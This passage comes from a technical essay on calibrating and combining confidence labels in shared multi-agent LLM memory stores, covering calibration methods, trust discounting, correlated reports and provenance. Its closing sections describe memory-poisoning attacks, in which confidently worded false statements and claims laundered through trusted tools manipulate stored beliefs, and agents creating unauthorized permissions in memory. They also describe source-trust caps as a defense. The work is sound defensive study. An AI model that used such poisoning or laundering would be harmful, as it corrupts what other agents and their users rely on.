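Platt scaling did well throughout, but binning left the MMLU labels worse than they were without correction. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), however, found that binning and isotonic regression were about as good as Platt scaling with larger training sets. It also found temperature scaling generally ineffective.

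A useful correction may need few audited entries. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that 50 checked answers substantially reduced calibration error on mathematics problems. They corrected token probabilities, so the number may differ for stated confidence. Harder problems required fewer checked answers, because a small sample of easy problems contains hardly any confident mistakes to learn from. For the same reason, an audit of a writer that is nearly always right would need more entries.

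### Why correction can't improve discrimination

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, used Platt scaling and isotonic regression to correct the stated confidence of 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered grade-school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions from TruthfulQA, and Shen fitted the corrections on 200 checked questions from each test. Both methods improved calibration in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and test. The exception was the largest Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, which was already well calibrated and became slightly less so with either method.

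Platt scaling cut the smallest Gemma model's calibration error on the science questions from 0.687 to 0.030, but its labels still barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.516, where 0.5 is chance. The model was right on 25.5% of the questions, and the correction mostly reflected that rate, which anyone could estimate from the same 200 answers without looking at the labels.

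Shen proves that this limit is general. A strictly increasing correction keeps all entries in the same order, so any cut-off on the corrected scale accepts the same entries as some cut-off on the original scale. The correction therefore can't change the AUROC or the error rate among, for example, the half of the entries with the highest labels. Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever its slope is positive, as it was in all 22 cases. Isotonic regression can lose detail by giving different labels the same corrected value. On average it reduced about 20 distinct confidence levels to about 5, and in the worst cases to one.

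Across the 22 combinations, the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Shen looked for cut-offs above which a model's error rate would stay below 20%, with 95% confidence. Only three combinations had one, and none had one for a 10% error rate, partly because 200 questions are too few to prove such a strict limit. These are small models, and the best large models on ConfidenceBench separate right from wrong answers much better.

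A correction can reorder entries if it doesn't always increase with the label. If a writer put high labels mostly on its wrong entries, the likelihood ratio for a high label would be below 1, and C would rightly trust entries with high labels less. But such a correction uses only information already in the labels. No function of the label alone can separate A's 120 right entries with high labels from the 45 wrong ones, because it gives equal labels equal values.

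Separating them requires other information, such as the topic. Suppose 95 of A's 165 high-labeled entries concern documented facts, and 85 of those are right. The other 70 concern undocumented behavior, and 35 of those are right. C can then assign an 89% chance of being right to each documented entry and 50% to each of the others. These estimates are much more useful than 73% for every entry, but the improvement comes entirely from knowing the topic.

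### When the record no longer applies

A correction fitted to one writer on one kind of task can fail badly for other writers or tasks. In Shen's tests, the best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A 90% label becomes 91% at the first temperature and 56% at the second. Shen also took cut-offs that kept errors below 20% on the science questions. With the same cut-offs on TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded that limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

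A correction can transfer well from one set of problems to another but badly in the opposite direction. Ma and colleagues fitted corrections on an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the isotonic correction from the easier set reduced calibration error on the harder set by 0.209, while the correction from the harder set increased calibration error on the easier set by 0.189. This is probably because the model was overconfident on both sets, so the correction from easy problems was too small but still helped, while the one from hard problems was too large.

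A change of model can do more damage. When Ma and colleagues used a Platt correction fitted to Qwen3 4B on Llama's answers to the easier problems, the error in Llama's confidence rose by 0.658, to about 0.82. Llama got 82% of these problems right, so the error would have been about the same if it had stated zero confidence in every answer. An agent may keep its name when its developer replaces the model it runs on, and C would then be using another model's record without knowing it. Records should therefore include the model version. Shen found that fitting a separate temperature for each task, instead of one for everything, lowered the average error only from 0.157 to 0.155, while fitting one for each combination of model and task lowered it to 0.072.

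The record can also go out of date when the writer hasn't changed. In the example with documented and undocumented facts, suppose the developer tells all agents to stop storing anything already in a manual. A works and labels claims exactly as before, but only undocumented claims now reach the store. A stored claim with a high label now has a 50% chance of being correct, but the correction still gives 73%.

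Rewriting has a similar effect. If the audit covered A's original notes but C reads them after four handoffs, the 73% may have fallen to 59%, as in the earlier example. The audit should therefore sample the versions C reads.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes the Conflict Resolution Tracer, a system that chooses between conflicting entries and takes several precautions of this kind. It keeps a separate record for each agent in each domain, so an agent with a good record in coding still starts at a neutral 0.5 in medicine. Each record also moves back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days. For high-stakes decisions, the system uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, which penalizes short records. A writer with 9 right entries out of 10 gets 0.60, slightly less than the 0.63 A gets for 140 out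 of 200.

Returning to 0.5 is cautious but not always accurate. If comparable writers are right 70% of the time, 0.7 is a better estimate for an agent without a recent record.

### Discounting testimony

An older approach asks how far to trust the writer, without fitting a curve to its labels. It comes from evidence theory, which the mathematician Glenn Shafer developed in the 1970s. A report divides one unit of belief into b for the claim being true, d for it being false and u for undecided. If t is the reader's trust in the source, from 0 to 1, Shafer's rule for discounting the report is

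b′ = t × b, d′ = t × d, u′ = 1 − t + t × u

Mercier, Quost and Denœux (2006) explain the rule with a simple model in *Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework*. The reader accepts the whole report if the source is reliable and learns nothing from it otherwise. In their example, a sensor's report splits belief equally between an airplane and a rocket. A reader whose trust in the sensor is 0.6 assigns 0.3 to each and leaves 0.4 undecided.

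Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang set out in 2001 in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, uses the same rule and can derive the trust from a track record. Let N be the number of checked entries plus 2. If r of them were right and s were wrong, the reader's opinion of the writer is

b = r/N, d = s/N, u = 2/N

and the reader uses this b as t. To turn an opinion back into a single probability, the reader divides the undecided part according to a base rate a, which gives b + a × u.

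A's record gives t = 140/202 = 0.69. Discounting a label of 0.9 by multiplying by t gives 0.62 for true and 0.07 for false, with 0.31 undecided. With a base rate of 0.7, the probability that the memory is true is 0.62 + 0.7 × 0.31 = 0.84, which is 11 percentage points higher than the audit supports.

The error comes from using A's accuracy to measure trust. The rule in effect averages the label and the base rate, with weights t and 1 − t, so t should reflect how informative the labels are. To get 73% from a label of 0.9 and a base rate of 0.7, t would have to be only 0.14. Mercier and colleagues describe a way to learn the discount from checked cases, by minimizing the squared gap between the discounted beliefs and the truth. With a base rate of 0.7, this method would set t to 0.14 for A's high labels. But once C has checked cases, it could use Platt scaling or binning instead.

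Subjective logic is more useful when the record is short. It estimates a writer's accuracy as (r + 2a)/(r + s + 2), where r is the number of right entries, s is the number of wrong ones, and a is the base rate. The estimate starts at the base rate and moves toward the writer's observed accuracy as entries accumulate. If one of five entries in a bin was right and the base rate is 0.7, the formula gives 34% instead of 20%.

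The rule also treats distrust as a lack of information. In Jøsang's courtroom example, a judge who distrusts a witness is left with no opinion about the claim. This is sensible if the witness is guessing, but if the witness is nearly always wrong, the testimony is good evidence for the opposite, which Bayes' rule can use and Shafer's rule can't. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) discusses a simpler rule with a worse fault, which is that a source certain that a claim was false would convince the reader completely, however little the reader trusted it.

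Mercier and colleagues extend Shafer's rule to sources whose reliability depends on which answer is true. For example, an agent that monitors a service might always recognize when the service is working but miss half of its outages. The agent's note that the service is down then deserves more trust than its note that the service is up, but a single trust score would discount both notes equally.

Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, object that the standard rule handles evidence strangely. Suppose A sent 20 test requests at the claimed rate and 18 succeeded. If C discounts this result with t = 0.69, it counts as only about 3.4 observations. A result from 2,000 requests with the same success rate would count as about 4.5. They propose scaling the number of observations instead, which with a weight of 0.69 would give about 14 and 1,386.

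The better rule depends on why C doubts A. If A's testing tool may be broken, 2,000 tests are hardly more informative than 20, and the standard rule is reasonable. If each test has its own independent chance of error, scaling makes more sense.

Researchers still use these methods. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) includes subjective logic among its models of trust. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), Wu, Song and colleagues use subjective logic to measure agreement among language models in a debate. They leave out stated confidence, which they consider misleading even after calibration.

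### Singh's belief-updating experiments

The memory store can also apply Bayes' rule itself. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested Nous, a system that keeps a probability for every possible value of an attribute, such as a person's employer. When a statement with reliability r arrives, Nous multiplies the probability of the stated value by r and that of each of the other n − 1 values by (1 − r)/(n − 1), then rescales them all to add up to 1.

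Singh first compared Bayesian updating with keeping the newest value on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. Bayesian updating brought no overall gain on 385 questions from three conversations. It scored 69.6 against the simpler method's 72.5 when a model judged the answers, and 36.8 against 36.3 on word overlap, a stricter measure.

This barely tested reliability weighting, because the system gave every statement the same reliability. LoCoMo also contains few conflicting claims. In a simulation with conflicting claims, Bayesian updating scored 67.1 when all statements had the same reliability, while keeping the newest value scored 73.5. When the reliability values reflected how trustworthy each source really was, Bayesian updating scored 100 and keeping the newest value scored 74.3.

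Singh then had a language model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording. It gave confident statements an average of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. The test had 60 short synthetic scenarios in which an attribute changes or someone gets it wrong, and the system must give the attribute's current value. The last column shows the results for a language model that read all the statements in order.

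| Type of scenario | Weighted by reliability | Newest value | Most frequent value | Model reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value with noise | 100 | 42 | 100 | 75 |
| Reliable and unreliable claims conflict | 100 | 25 | 0 | 83 |
| Clear change | 100 | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Average of the four | 100 | 67 | 46 | 90 |
| Confidence inverted | 0 | 42 | 50 | 17 |

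In the inverted scenarios, the true value was hedged and a false one was stated with confidence. Singh included them as a check, expecting the weighting to fail. In the other four types, confidence matched correctness by design, so the score of 100 shows that the weighting works when the labels are good, but not how often real notes have good labels. By these averages, weighting would still beat keeping the newest value if up to about 44% of cases were inverted, but only if confidence were a perfect guide to correctness in all the others. GPT-4o's labels on MMLU-Pro were far from a perfect guide.

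Nous also treats a hedge as stronger evidence than it usually is. A note that a limit "may be 60" is ordinarily weak evidence for 60. But suppose Nous gives 80% probability to a limit of 600 and 20% to a limit of 60. If the note has a reliability of 0.23, it would lower the probability of 60 to 7%. With n possible values, a statement lowers the probability of the value it names whenever its reliability is below 1/n.

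A track record could correct both problems. Singh's reliability scores come from a fixed rubric for wording, so they don't reflect how often a given writer's hedged or confident statements prove right. If an audit showed that a writer's hedged claims were right more often than its confident ones, the likelihood ratios would give the hedged claims more weight. This works only if the writer's habits are stable. An attacker can change style at will, which is why Singh caps trust by source instead of relying on wording.

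### When discounting beats ignoring

For A, discounting the label is better than accepting it but barely better than ignoring it. If all of A's high labels are exactly 0.9, accepting them gives a Brier score of 0.228 on those 165 entries (lower is better). Ignoring them and using 70% gives 0.199, and discounting them to 73% gives 0.198.

The label is worth using when the writer is better at telling its right entries from its wrong ones. For example, another writer might also be right in 140 of 200 cases but put high labels on only 13 of its 60 wrong entries. Its high-labeled entries would be right 90% of the time and its low-labeled ones 30%. Discounting the labels by this record gives a Brier score of 0.129 over all 200 entries, compared with 0.210 for ignoring them.

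The corrected label must also be able to change what C does. If C looks up any claim with less than an 80% chance of being right, it will look up all of A's entries, whether it uses 57%, 70% or 73%. If the cut-off is 65%, C will look up the entries with low labels and accept the rest, while an agent that ignored the labels would accept them all.

Discounting is therefore worthwhile when an audit of comparable entries shows a clear difference in accuracy between high and low labels, and C would act differently on the corrected figures. Otherwise C should use the writer's average accuracy. Calibration also makes the confidence of different models comparable (*When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, 2026). C can then compare a claim from A with one from a writer that uses the scale differently, though combining several labels on one claim also requires knowing whether the writers worked independently.

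A writer's track record can help even if the reader ignores confidence labels. The Conflict Resolution Tracer stores each writer's stated confidence but doesn't use it to choose between entries. It scores entries by recency, verified evidence and the writer's track record, and leaves a conflict open when the scores are close. On a synthetic benchmark, it settled 58% of conflicts and got 69% of those right. When Jlassi and colleagues gave every writer the same neutral record, it settled only 33% and got 63% of those right. Keeping the newest entry settled 97% and got 59% of those right, so it produced more correct answers but also many more wrong ones. On a set of real rumors, the full system was more accurate than keeping the newest entry, but the difference was within sampling error.

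The reading model may be able to judge a writer's track record on its own. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models saw the histories of four other agents and had to identify the most reliable one. Most were right more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, a harder science test, the leading models stayed above 85%, but two small models managed only 40% to 52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Picking the best of four writers is also easier than working out that a 0.9 label from one of them should be read as 73%.

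## Telling corroboration from repetition

A memory store often holds several entries that support the same claim. Agent C can use a corrected label to judge how far to trust one entry, but to combine entries it also needs to know whether their writers had separate evidence. A second report can justify much more confidence in the claim if it is independent of the first, but no more if it is a copy.

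### Two reports at 80%

Suppose A and agent D have both stored the rate limit as 600. C starts with even odds on the claim, and either report alone would justify 80% confidence. If the reports are independent, both are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. In the remaining 0.32, one is right and the other wrong, which is impossible here because they agree. The chance that the claim is true is therefore

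0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%

If D copied A's entry, D is right exactly when A is, and C should stay at 80%.

Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no rule that uses only the reports and their accuracy can give the right answer both for independent reports and for copies. The best compromise here is 87%, which is 7 points too low if the reports are independent and 7 points too high if they are copies.

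Some belief stores combine evidence with a rule called noisy-OR, which gives a higher figure:

1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.8) = 96%

*Split the Labor* (2026) explains that noisy-OR treats each report as an independent sufficient cause. This suits an outage that any of several unrelated faults could produce. But when two reports agree about one fact, it can't be that one is right and the other wrong, and noisy-OR still counts the 0.32 probability of that case as support.

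The error is larger for weak reports. If the starting odds are even, two reports that each warrant 50% confidence add no evidence, but noisy-OR combines them into 75%. A's high labels raised C's estimate only from a base rate of 70% to 73%. Two independent reports of that kind would justify 75%, but noisy-OR gives 93%. Noisy-OR also doesn't account for the base rate, contrary evidence or dependence between reports.

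*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BeliefMem, a store that keeps several possible conclusions side by side and updates confidence in them using noisy-OR. After repeated timeouts, for example, it can record both that a service has failed and that it is temporarily limiting requests. A new conclusion starts with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9, and each supporting observation raises it, up to a cap of 0.99. Four observations at 0.7 reach the cap, even if they all come from the same source. A single observation supporting a rival conclusion cuts the confidence to 0.25, however much support had built up.

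BeliefMem still ranks conclusions well. In one test, the true conclusion ended up with the highest figure in 87.7% of cases. Liao and colleagues describe the figures as scores for ranking and updating, not calibrated probabilities. C could therefore use them to choose between conclusions, but not to decide whether a claim is safe to act on.

### How copies enter a shared store

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. A shared memory store can create such copies without anyone noticing. For example, agent B restates agent A's entry in a project summary, a consolidation job saves its own summary beside the original notes, and agent C's search returns all three.

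Agents that read one another's answers can make this worse. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) describes agents treating repetition of an unsupported claim as evidence and then repeating the claim themselves. In tests with six agents over five rounds, such claims had a reproduction number of 1.08, meaning they spread slightly faster than they died out. A defense lowered this to 0.81, but it isolated unreliable agents and included outside fact-checking, so the result doesn't show how much double counting contributed.

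Agents can also make the same mistake without copying each other, particularly if they run on the same model. Bara had a small language model estimate a fictional company's revenue from synthetic memos, each with its own error, and pooled the estimates into a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one reading of one memo, the range contained it in 94.0% of cases. With 32 readings of the same memo, treated as independent, the range became much too narrow and contained the true revenue in only 26.3% of cases. With 16 readings of 16 different memos, the figure was 92.7%, so the number of reports was not itself the problem.

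The model's misreadings of a given memo had a correlation of 0.72. In Bara's model, m reports whose total errors have correlation ρ are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent reports. The total error includes the memo's own error as well as the misreading, and Bara's estimates put ρ at about 0.81. The 32 readings were therefore worth only 1.22 independent reports, and no number of further readings could bring that above 1.23. If the misreadings had been independent of one another, the limit would have been about 3. These figures come from one small model and one kind of arithmetic task, but they are a reason not to treat five copies of a model as five witnesses.

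### Counting origins instead of entries

The best remedy is to use provenance to trace each entry back to the original evidence. C can then count original sources instead of entries. If B's summary and the deployment guide both come from A's note, the three entries count as one report.

Counting entries can favor false claims. In a simulation by Singh, four trusted entries outvoted three false ones but lost every time to ten false ones. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) calls such results false majorities and argues that a store should estimate the effective number of independent sources.

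Without provenance, a developer might try to recognize copies by their wording. Bara tested this with sets of four reports that came from either one memo or four, and varied the wording of their explanations independently of the number of memos. A program that grouped similar texts found 1.43 more groups when the wording differed, but only 0.04 more when there were four memos instead of one. Bara made the wording misleading on purpose, so similarity may be a better clue in ordinary text. It still can't prove whether reports share a source, since a good paraphrase looks independent and two careful readers of different sources may write the same sentence.

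Even separate origins are not always independent. Two web pages may both have copied an old manual that no longer exists, and a provenance record that starts with those pages wouldn't show this. A model's training is also a hidden source, because two agents may use it to fill gaps in different documents with the same false belief.

The opposite mistake is to count every origin only once. If A read the manual and D tested the same service's response to heavy traffic, both findings depend on the service's documentation and behavior that day, but D's test still adds something. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) measured how much such reports should add and whether models weigh them correctly. They gave models six reports on a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources, and each report was right 65% of the time. They varied the correlation between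 reports from the same source and told the models what it was.

The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and how Claude Haiku 5.5 handled them. Error is the average squared distance from the correct probability.

| Correlation | Correct weight | Haiku's weight | Haiku's error | Error when told to count each source once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
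| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight throughout, and telling it to count each source once helped only when the reports were highly correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already gave almost exactly the correct probability in nearly all of the 2,976 cases, so the instruction could only make their answers worse. When the reports were independent, it moved their answers about 21 percentage points away from the correct probability (a squared error of 0.044).

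A gentler note did almost no harm to any of the four main models. It explained that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source can still add something, and that the model should avoid both over-counting and under-counting. The gentler note is a safer default for a reading agent, though the strict rule worked better on copies for Haiku.

A real store rarely records the correlation. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact figures with a verbal description of the dependence, Opus matched the fully informed answer in only 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. The models had less information, so many of these mismatches may have been reasonable. But the near-perfect scores depended on receiving numbers that C would have to estimate.

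If C does have an estimate, it can put it into the earlier calculation. When the correlation between two reports being right is ρ, their agreement at 80% each justifies

(0.64 + 0.16ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ)

This gives 94% when the correlation ρ is 0, 89% when it is 0.3, 83% when it is 0.7, and 80% when it is 1.

### Covariance intersection and unknown dependence

Engineers face the same problem in sensor fusion, which combines measurements from several instruments. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists reasons robots' estimates may be correlated to an unknown degree, including shared starting assumptions, overlapping observations and relayed information. All three have close equivalents in a memory store.

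The classical solution is covariance intersection, which *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) credits to Julier and Uhlmann. Suppose two sensors estimate the same quantity as x₁ and x₂, with error variances P₁ and P₂. For a weight ω between 0 and 1, the combined variance P and estimate x are

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂]

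*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates, each with variance 1. If they were independent, the combined variance would be 0.5. Covariance intersection keeps it at 1, because the second estimate might be a copy of the first.

The method never understates the error, whatever the true correlation, provided that the original variances don't understate it. But it wastes independent evidence. *State Estimation* (2026) describes it as treating all the data as fully correlated. For a single quantity, its variance can't be lower than the better sensor's. It can do better when the sensors have different strengths, for example if one measures distance well and the other measures direction well.

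A claim in text has no variance, but C can do something similar by averaging the log-odds of the reports. Starting from even odds, two reports at 80% combine to 80%. Reports at 90% and 70% combine to 82%, whereas treating them as independent would give 95%. Averaging doesn't add confidence just because the reports agree. Taking the highest label wouldn't either, but it would favor the most overconfident writer.

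The guarantee from sensor fusion doesn't automatically apply here. If two writers label claims 0.9 but are right 73% of the time, averaging their labels still gives 0.9, so C should correct each label before combining them. C should also merge known copies first. If the 90% report appears twice beside the 70% report, averaging the log-odds gives 85% instead of 82%.

When memories are stored as text, an agent must also decide whether two entries make the same claim. Two sensors may be known to measure the same distance, but "600 requests a minute" and "600 for paid accounts" only partly support each other. Agreement on an exact number can also be stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no question. If ten limits were equally plausible and errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong ones, two independent reports of 600, each with 80% confidence, would justify 99% confidence in that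 limit. However, copying also produces exact matches, so C should use the 99% figure only if it has good reason to think the reports are independent.

### Σ-Mem

Developers can also learn from past results which agents to trust and which tend to fail together. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) presents a memory built for this purpose. A central model has to choose among several peer models' answers to a question, and the memory stores the peers' track records instead of the content of their answers.

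For each peer, it keeps a matrix M that records competence on different kinds of questions. The central model turns a question into a vector φ of length 1, so that similar questions have similar vectors. Once the right answer is known, c is +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong, and the matrix becomes

M ← γM + ηc φφᵀ

Here γ is slightly below 1 and makes old results fade, while η sets the weight of a new result. The peer's score on a new question is φᵀMφ, which is the sum of its past results, each weighted by how recent it is and by the squared similarity between the old question and the new one. A peer can therefore score well on mathematics questions and badly on reading questions. Apart from the fading, no single result can change a score by more than η.

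A second matrix, G, records which peers succeed and fail together. After each question, Σ-Mem subtracts the peers' average result from each peer's own. If two peers are wrong and a third is right, the results −1, −1 and +1 become −⅔, −⅔ and +4/3. For each pair, Σ-Mem then multiplies the two adjusted results and adds the product to a total that fades over time, so the link between the two failing peers becomes more positive. In the most dangerous case, when all the peers make the same mistake, every adjusted result is zero and Σ-Mem records nothing about their shared failure.

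To choose an answer, the central model judges how far to trust each peer's answer while Σ-Mem adjusts the model's activations according to that peer's record. The system then uses G to estimate which peers are right. A positive link pulls two peers' estimates together, so a favorable judgment of one raises trust in the other. This uses the pattern of shared failures, but it isn't the same as counting the peers' agreement as only one piece of evidence.

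Feng and colleagues trained the system on 2,963 tasks in mathematics, reading and programming, with three small peers and five central models from the Qwen family. They then tested it on 17,403 questions from six other benchmarks, during which Σ-Mem kept learning from the correct answer after each prediction. The ranges in the table cover the five central models.

| Method | All questions | BBH | The other five benchmarks |
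|---|---|---|---|
| Best single peer overall | 57.5% | 28.7% | 74.8% |
| Majority vote | 59.1% | 22.8% | 80.8% |
| Peer with the highest memory score | 60.7% | 28.4–28.5% | 79.9–80.0% |
| Vote weighted by memory scores | 60.9–61.0% | 27.3–27.7% | 80.9% |
| Central model with full Σ-Mem | 59.9–61.3% | 28.2–29.3% | 78.5–80.4% |

Every version of Σ-Mem beat both majority voting and the best single peer overall, but almost all of the gain over majority voting came from BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems. One peer was right on 28.7% of these and the other two on 10.7% and 12.8%, so the better peer often lost the vote. On the other benchmarks, majority voting was about as good as weighted voting and better than the full system. These results are good evidence that it helps to remember which peers are good at what, but they provide little evidence about shared failures, because neither the memory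 score nor the weighted vote uses G.

A different test does isolate G. The researchers swapped answers between a strong peer and a weaker one in 0%, 50%, 70% or 90% of eligible cases, so that past reputations became misleading. Adding G improved accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of central model and swap rate, by up to 3.1 points. At the 50% swap rate, however, four of the five central models did worse with Σ-Mem than without it, because a mixed history steered them towards the wrong peer.

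### Late or missing feedback

Σ-Mem requires feedback after each task on whether every peer was right, including those whose answers the system didn't use. In the experiments, answer keys supplied that feedback. But Agent C may learn that a job failed without learning whether A's rate limit caused the failure, and it may never test D's competing figure.

Feng and colleagues also varied the amount of feedback, revealing the results for a random 5% to 100% of questions. Accuracy rose as feedback became more common. Without feedback on a question, the system only lets its old records fade. Every peer's scores shrink by the same factor, so the peers' ranking on any given question stays the same. A peer that was best before feedback stopped will keep ranking first even if its developer has since replaced it with a worse model.

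Real feedback is also unlikely to be missing at random. People notice a job that crashes sooner than one that runs with a limit set well below the true one, so an agent whose mistakes cause no visible failure may build up a good record it doesn't deserve.

The researchers did not test late feedback, but the formula for M suggests a simple way to handle it, because each matrix is a sum of results in which older ones count less. If a result arrives d updates late, the system can multiply it by γᵈ before adding it, and M will be the same as if the result had arrived on time. To do this, the system has to keep the question's vector and the time of the answer. The correction can't undo choices made in the meantime. If the result never comes, C has to fall back on counting origins, which doesn't require knowing who was right.

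## Limiting trust by where a memory came from

A source cap limits trust in an entry to the trust its original source deserves, however confident the entry sounds. Agent C can apply one without knowing how accurate A's earlier labels were, as long as it knows where A's claim came from. If A found the rate limit in a forum post, C would trust the entry no more than it trusts forum posts, even with a label of 0.9. This works only if every rewrite of the entry keeps the record that the claim came from a forum. The cap also limits trust in true claims that come from weak sources.

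### What a provenance record holds

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, attach a detailed record to every entry. For B's project summary, it would look roughly like this:

| Field | Value for B's summary |
|---|---|
| Writer | Agent B |
| Time of writing | Date and time |
| Source fingerprint | A code computed from the forum post, which would differ if anyone changed the post |
| Context fingerprint | A similar code for everything B had in its context |
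| Parent entries | A's note |
| Weight of each parent | 0.9, an estimate of how much A's note influenced the summary |
| Trust level | External, the lowest of four levels, inherited from the forum post |
| Signature | B's cryptographic signature over all the other fields |

The signature shows that B wrote the entry and that nobody has altered it since, but not that B's material was sound. Ouyang and Hou tested a store that checked only signatures. The store rejected false entries from unknown writers but accepted false claims that an agent had summarized from an outside document, because the agent's signature was genuine. Links to parent entries solve this problem by connecting the summary to the document it came from.

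Those links have to be kept through every merge and summary, and it is safer for software to add them than to ask the model to name its sources. By default, MemLineage treats whatever the agent has just retrieved as a possible parent of the next entry it writes. Many systems do much less, and Ding and colleagues describe provenance as usually the first thing consolidation destroys. They also point out that a log nobody can alter makes the past easy to audit but makes it hard to honor a person's request to delete their data.

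A memory store can also record who wrote its entries and fail to use that information. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) reports this fault in its own system, which was supposed to adjust how fast it forgets entries based on how much it trusts their authors. The formula ran for every fact but had no effect, because the software looked for the author in a table that didn't list authors and then assumed full trust. Another table listed an author for all 4,340 entries, but only 106 of those names were readable, so correcting the lookup would have achieved little.

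It is also easy to read too much into provenance. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what influenced a decision from the evidence that supports it. A false memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. The link from B's summary to A's note shows that B had access to the note, but that is no reason to think the note is right.

### Likely to be true, or allowed to drive an action

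Confidence in a claim is separate from permission to act on it, and the claim's source affects both. For example, a new bank account number in a supplier's email is probably genuine, but an agent shouldn't pay into the account based on the email alone.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, define authority separately for each use of a claim. For example, a calendar tool can establish that a time slot is free, but not that the user wants to book it. Their authority labels are deliberately not measures of truth or confidence.

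Intelligence services have long made a related distinction between the reliability of a source and the credibility of its information. In a grading scheme that NATO members use, often called the Admiralty code, a letter from A to F rates the source and a number from 1 to 6 rates the information. A B4 report is doubtful but comes from a usually reliable source, while an E2 report is probably true but comes from an unreliable one. A single score would place both near the middle and hide this difference. But the letter and the number both concern truth, so an agent's memory also needs a field for authority.

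*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studies memories that record permissions, restrictions and revocations. When an agent updates such a memory, it can create a permission that nobody gave, even without an attacker.

### Singh's source cap

Nous, the belief-updating memory described earlier, weights each statement by a reliability score that a model estimates from the wording. An attacker can exploit this by sounding sure. When Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative style, they received an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones. Singh wrote the statements and built the scoring component, so the test shows that an attacker could manipulate such a score, but it doesn't measure how often this would work on real systems.

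The remedy is to combine the score with a limit for the channel:

trust = min(source, content)

Here source is how much trust the channel deserves, and content is how reliable the wording makes the statement seem. Wording can lower an entry's trust but can't raise it above the channel's limit. If web pages have a source trust of 0.2, a confident false statement on one gets 0.2 instead of 0.96. If a user's statements have a source trust of 0.9, a hedged one might get 0.25.

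Singh tested the cap in a simulation. Four trusted statements established a true value, and an attacker then added false statements through a channel with a source trust of 0.2. The table shows how often the false value won in 400 trials of each combination.

| How the store chose a value | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
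| Weighted by wording alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted by capped trust | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the false statements the same source trust as the true ones, the false statements again prevailed over the true ones, so the protection came from the source-based cap and not from Bayesian updating itself.

Nous's update rule explains why even 50 false statements failed. With two possible values, Nous multiplies the odds of the value a statement names by r/(1 − r), where r is the statement's trust. Suppose the four true statements each have a trust of 0.9. Together they put the odds at 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1 in favor of the true value. At a trust of 0.2, each false statement multiplies the odds of the false value by 0.25, so repeating it makes that value less likely. At 0.5, false statements change nothing. At 0.55, each one multiplies the odds by 1.22, and 44 of them outweigh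 the four true ones. This fits Singh's finding that the cap holds against any number of false statements up to a source trust of 0.5 and fails above about 0.55.

Limiting trust also hurts honest sources because Nous can count a low-trust statement as evidence against the value it names. When Singh routed true corrections through a channel with a trust of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy was 21% in the noisiest scenarios and 88% where conflicts were rare. A milder rule would ignore statements from weak channels instead of counting them as contrary evidence. Singh didn't test this rule, and it would still keep the store from accepting true corrections from weak channels.

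The cap also failed when false statements came through a trusted tool that had read untrusted material. The attack succeeded every time if the entry took on the tool's trust level, but never if it kept the lower level of its original source. Singh assigned the sources' trust levels by hand and didn't build the difficult part, which is software that tracks where entries came from. A small demonstration with a coding assistant reproduced the cap's successes and failures, again under artificial conditions.

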